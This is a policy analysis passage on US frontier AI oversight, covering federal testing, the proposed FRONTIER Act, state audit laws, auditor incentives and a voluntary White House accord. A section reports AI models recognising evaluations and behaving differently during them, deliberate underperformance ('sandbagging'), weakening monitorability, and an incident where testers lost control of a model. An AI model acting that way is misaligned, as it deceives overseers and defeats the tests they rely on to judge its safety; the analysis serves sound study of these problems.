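The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, but it depends on the companies' cooperation. The White House considered compulsory reviews after Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do, but the order it issued in June 2026 set up only a voluntary scheme, according to CSIS. CAISI therefore can't punish developers for what its tests find, and California, which can punish them, has no routine technical access to their models.

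The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write rules, receive reports and license outside checkers. Developers' fees would cover only the cost of the register of companies, and Congress would have to fund the rest of the work. Funding for federal enforcement could therefore be as unreliable as funding for a developer's safety team.

### Models that recognise a test

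Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests deliberately, but an AI model can learn to recognise a test and behave differently during it without anyone intending this. A developer could therefore run every required test, report the results honestly and still be wrong about how the model behaves in use. Giving the regulator more staff would not solve this problem.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This does not prove that suspicion made the model behave better. If it is equally suspicious in ordinary use, it may behave just as well there.

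However, tests can provide much less evidence if the model recognises them. Suppose testers run 1,000 trials and see no dangerous behaviour. If the trials resemble real use, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the model misbehaves less than about 0.3 per cent of the time. Now suppose the model identifies 960 of the trials as likely tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 40 are informative, and at the same confidence level they rule out only rates above about 7 per cent. The testers would need about 25 times as many trials of the same kind to rule out rates above about 0.3 per cent again.

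Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). Kumari adds that a model could deliberately do worse on a test of dangerous abilities ("sandbag"), either on its own or because a person told it to. Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic, but it has only imperfect methods for measuring whether models notice they are being tested.

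If a model helps a tester design a weapon, it has shown that it can do so, whether or not it detected the test. Tests are therefore better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. They suit a duty to assess risk better than a duty to mitigate it, because compliance with a mitigation duty may depend on proof that the remaining risk is low.

Watching models in ordinary use could provide a second measurement, much as satellites did for air pollution. Developers commonly use one AI model to review another's actions and written reasoning. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this review possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. They also mention an incident during the institute's own testing, which shows that government testers can lose control of a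 model too.

The lack of reliable methods also limits what audits can establish. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law calls for severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that these requirements rely on methods that do not yet exist. Until they do, an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but has less basis for certifying that its model is safe.

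### State laws and the first audit mandate

California and New York both considered requiring outside checks, then dropped the requirement. According to CSIS, the first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE) included it but met fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Under both laws, developers now only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

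New York's law otherwise resembles California's, with the same computing threshold and a similar definition of catastrophe. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will also require large developers to file a statement of who owns them. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The higher penalty for repeat violations follows Harrington's model, in which regulators treat past violators more strictly, but $3 million is only 0.015 per cent of $20 billion in revenue.

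Illinois kept the audit requirement. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but large developers do not need to publish a framework or hire an auditor until January 2028. Its maximum penalties are the same as New York's.

### Who chooses the auditor, and what happens next

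In Gujarat, where plants chose and paid their own auditors, many auditors falsely reported that pollution was within the limits. The designs for auditing AI companies also let the company choose its auditor.

| Design | Who chooses and pays | What the auditor may see | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois annual audit | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents | A public summary and redacted report; the state can seek a penalty |
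| FRONTIER Act compliance audit | The developer | Records, staff and systems as well as documents | A public summary and redacted report; up to $1 million a day if the developer broke the law |
| FRONTIER Act check of adequacy | The developer, from licensed organisations | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Recommended corrections; an emergency order if catastrophe is imminent |
| White House Accord | The company | Apparently whatever the company and auditor agree | A report to a board committee, which should see that the company fixes the problem |

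Illinois forbids auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars audit fees that depend on the result. These rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor that writes a harsh report may still lose next year's contract. The Gujarat reform assigned auditors at random and repeated a sample of their work, but Illinois does neither. A developer can also forbid an auditor from copying documents or taking notes.

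The FRONTIER Act copies most of these terms for its compliance audit, which would apply to developers that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The auditor would check whether the company followed its published framework, so the audit would be of little use if the company promised too little in that framework.

The bill therefore adds a separate check for the largest companies, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in the same period. A licensed organisation would judge whether each company's plans and safeguards were adequate and, at least every six months, report to the government and the company at the same time. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, considers the combination flexible because it leaves detailed technical standards out of the law.

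Licensing gives checkers a reason to be strict. The government would revoke a checker's licence if models the checker had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the checker had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient correction. Without a licence, the checker would lose all its clients. But the bill would also protect licensed checkers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so most of the pressure to be strict would have to come from the threat of losing the licence.

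Adequacy is also a matter of opinion under the bill, so a developer could hire a checker that is more optimistic about the risk. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model offers benefits worth $50 billion and might cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. A checker that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent expects $10 billion of harm and approves the safeguards, while one that puts it at 10 per cent expects $100 billion and rejects them.

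After a bad report, the developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the checker would then give an opinion on whether that response was enough. The US House text penalises a developer that does not reply, but does not require it to accept every recommendation. Later regulations could make some corrections compulsory.

If the checker found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days after a preliminary finding, and for renewable 90-day periods after a full one. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes. At that rate, a developer would owe $600 million after 60 days. This would be the first US power over frontier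 models with an F, as defined earlier, as large as the EU's.

### Audits without a law

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI voluntarily agreed to outside audits on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. The two-page accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

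Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. They have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum standards for their internal controls, so the auditors may start work before they have an agreed standard to audit against.

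The accord could still bring in outside checks a year before Illinois does, and practice may help auditors develop better methods. The accord could also gain some legal force indirectly, since a company that falsely claims to have passed an audit may be sued for misleading the public. But a company could avoid that risk by publishing nothing about a bad audit.

How well an audit deters violations depends heavily on the penalties behind it. Suppose the company with $20 billion in revenue promises in its framework to run the cheap classifier, then secretly switches it off and saves $30 million over a year. An annual audit has an even chance of catching this. In Illinois, the expected penalty for a first violation would be $500,000, so the audit would have to deter the company mainly through the threat of bad publicity. Under the FRONTIER Act, which counts each day as a separate violation, the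 expected penalty could reach about $182 million, and the company would keep the classifier on. Under the accord, there would be no legal penalty.

### Whether federal law will replace state law

Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 and dropped it. That December, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override them. The narrower FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic AI risk. Its sponsors aim it at the California, New York and Illinois laws.

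The bill went to two House committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would leave general laws in place, so states could probably still bring cases like California's lawsuit against OpenAI. State attorneys general could also enforce the federal duties if they opted in. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the first federal compliance audits would be due in January 2028, the same month as those in Illinois.

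Illinois will let developers comply with a federal standard instead of its own, but only if the federal standard requires audits at least as rigorous. A federal law that bars states from imposing duties on developers would override this condition.

Replacing the state laws has risks even for people who prefer a single national rule. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, criticises it for displacing existing laws when its own provisions might not survive review, and for omitting whistleblower protections that were in an earlier federal proposal. If a court struck down the federal duties but left the ban on state laws in place, developers in the United States would have fewer binding safety duties than they have now.
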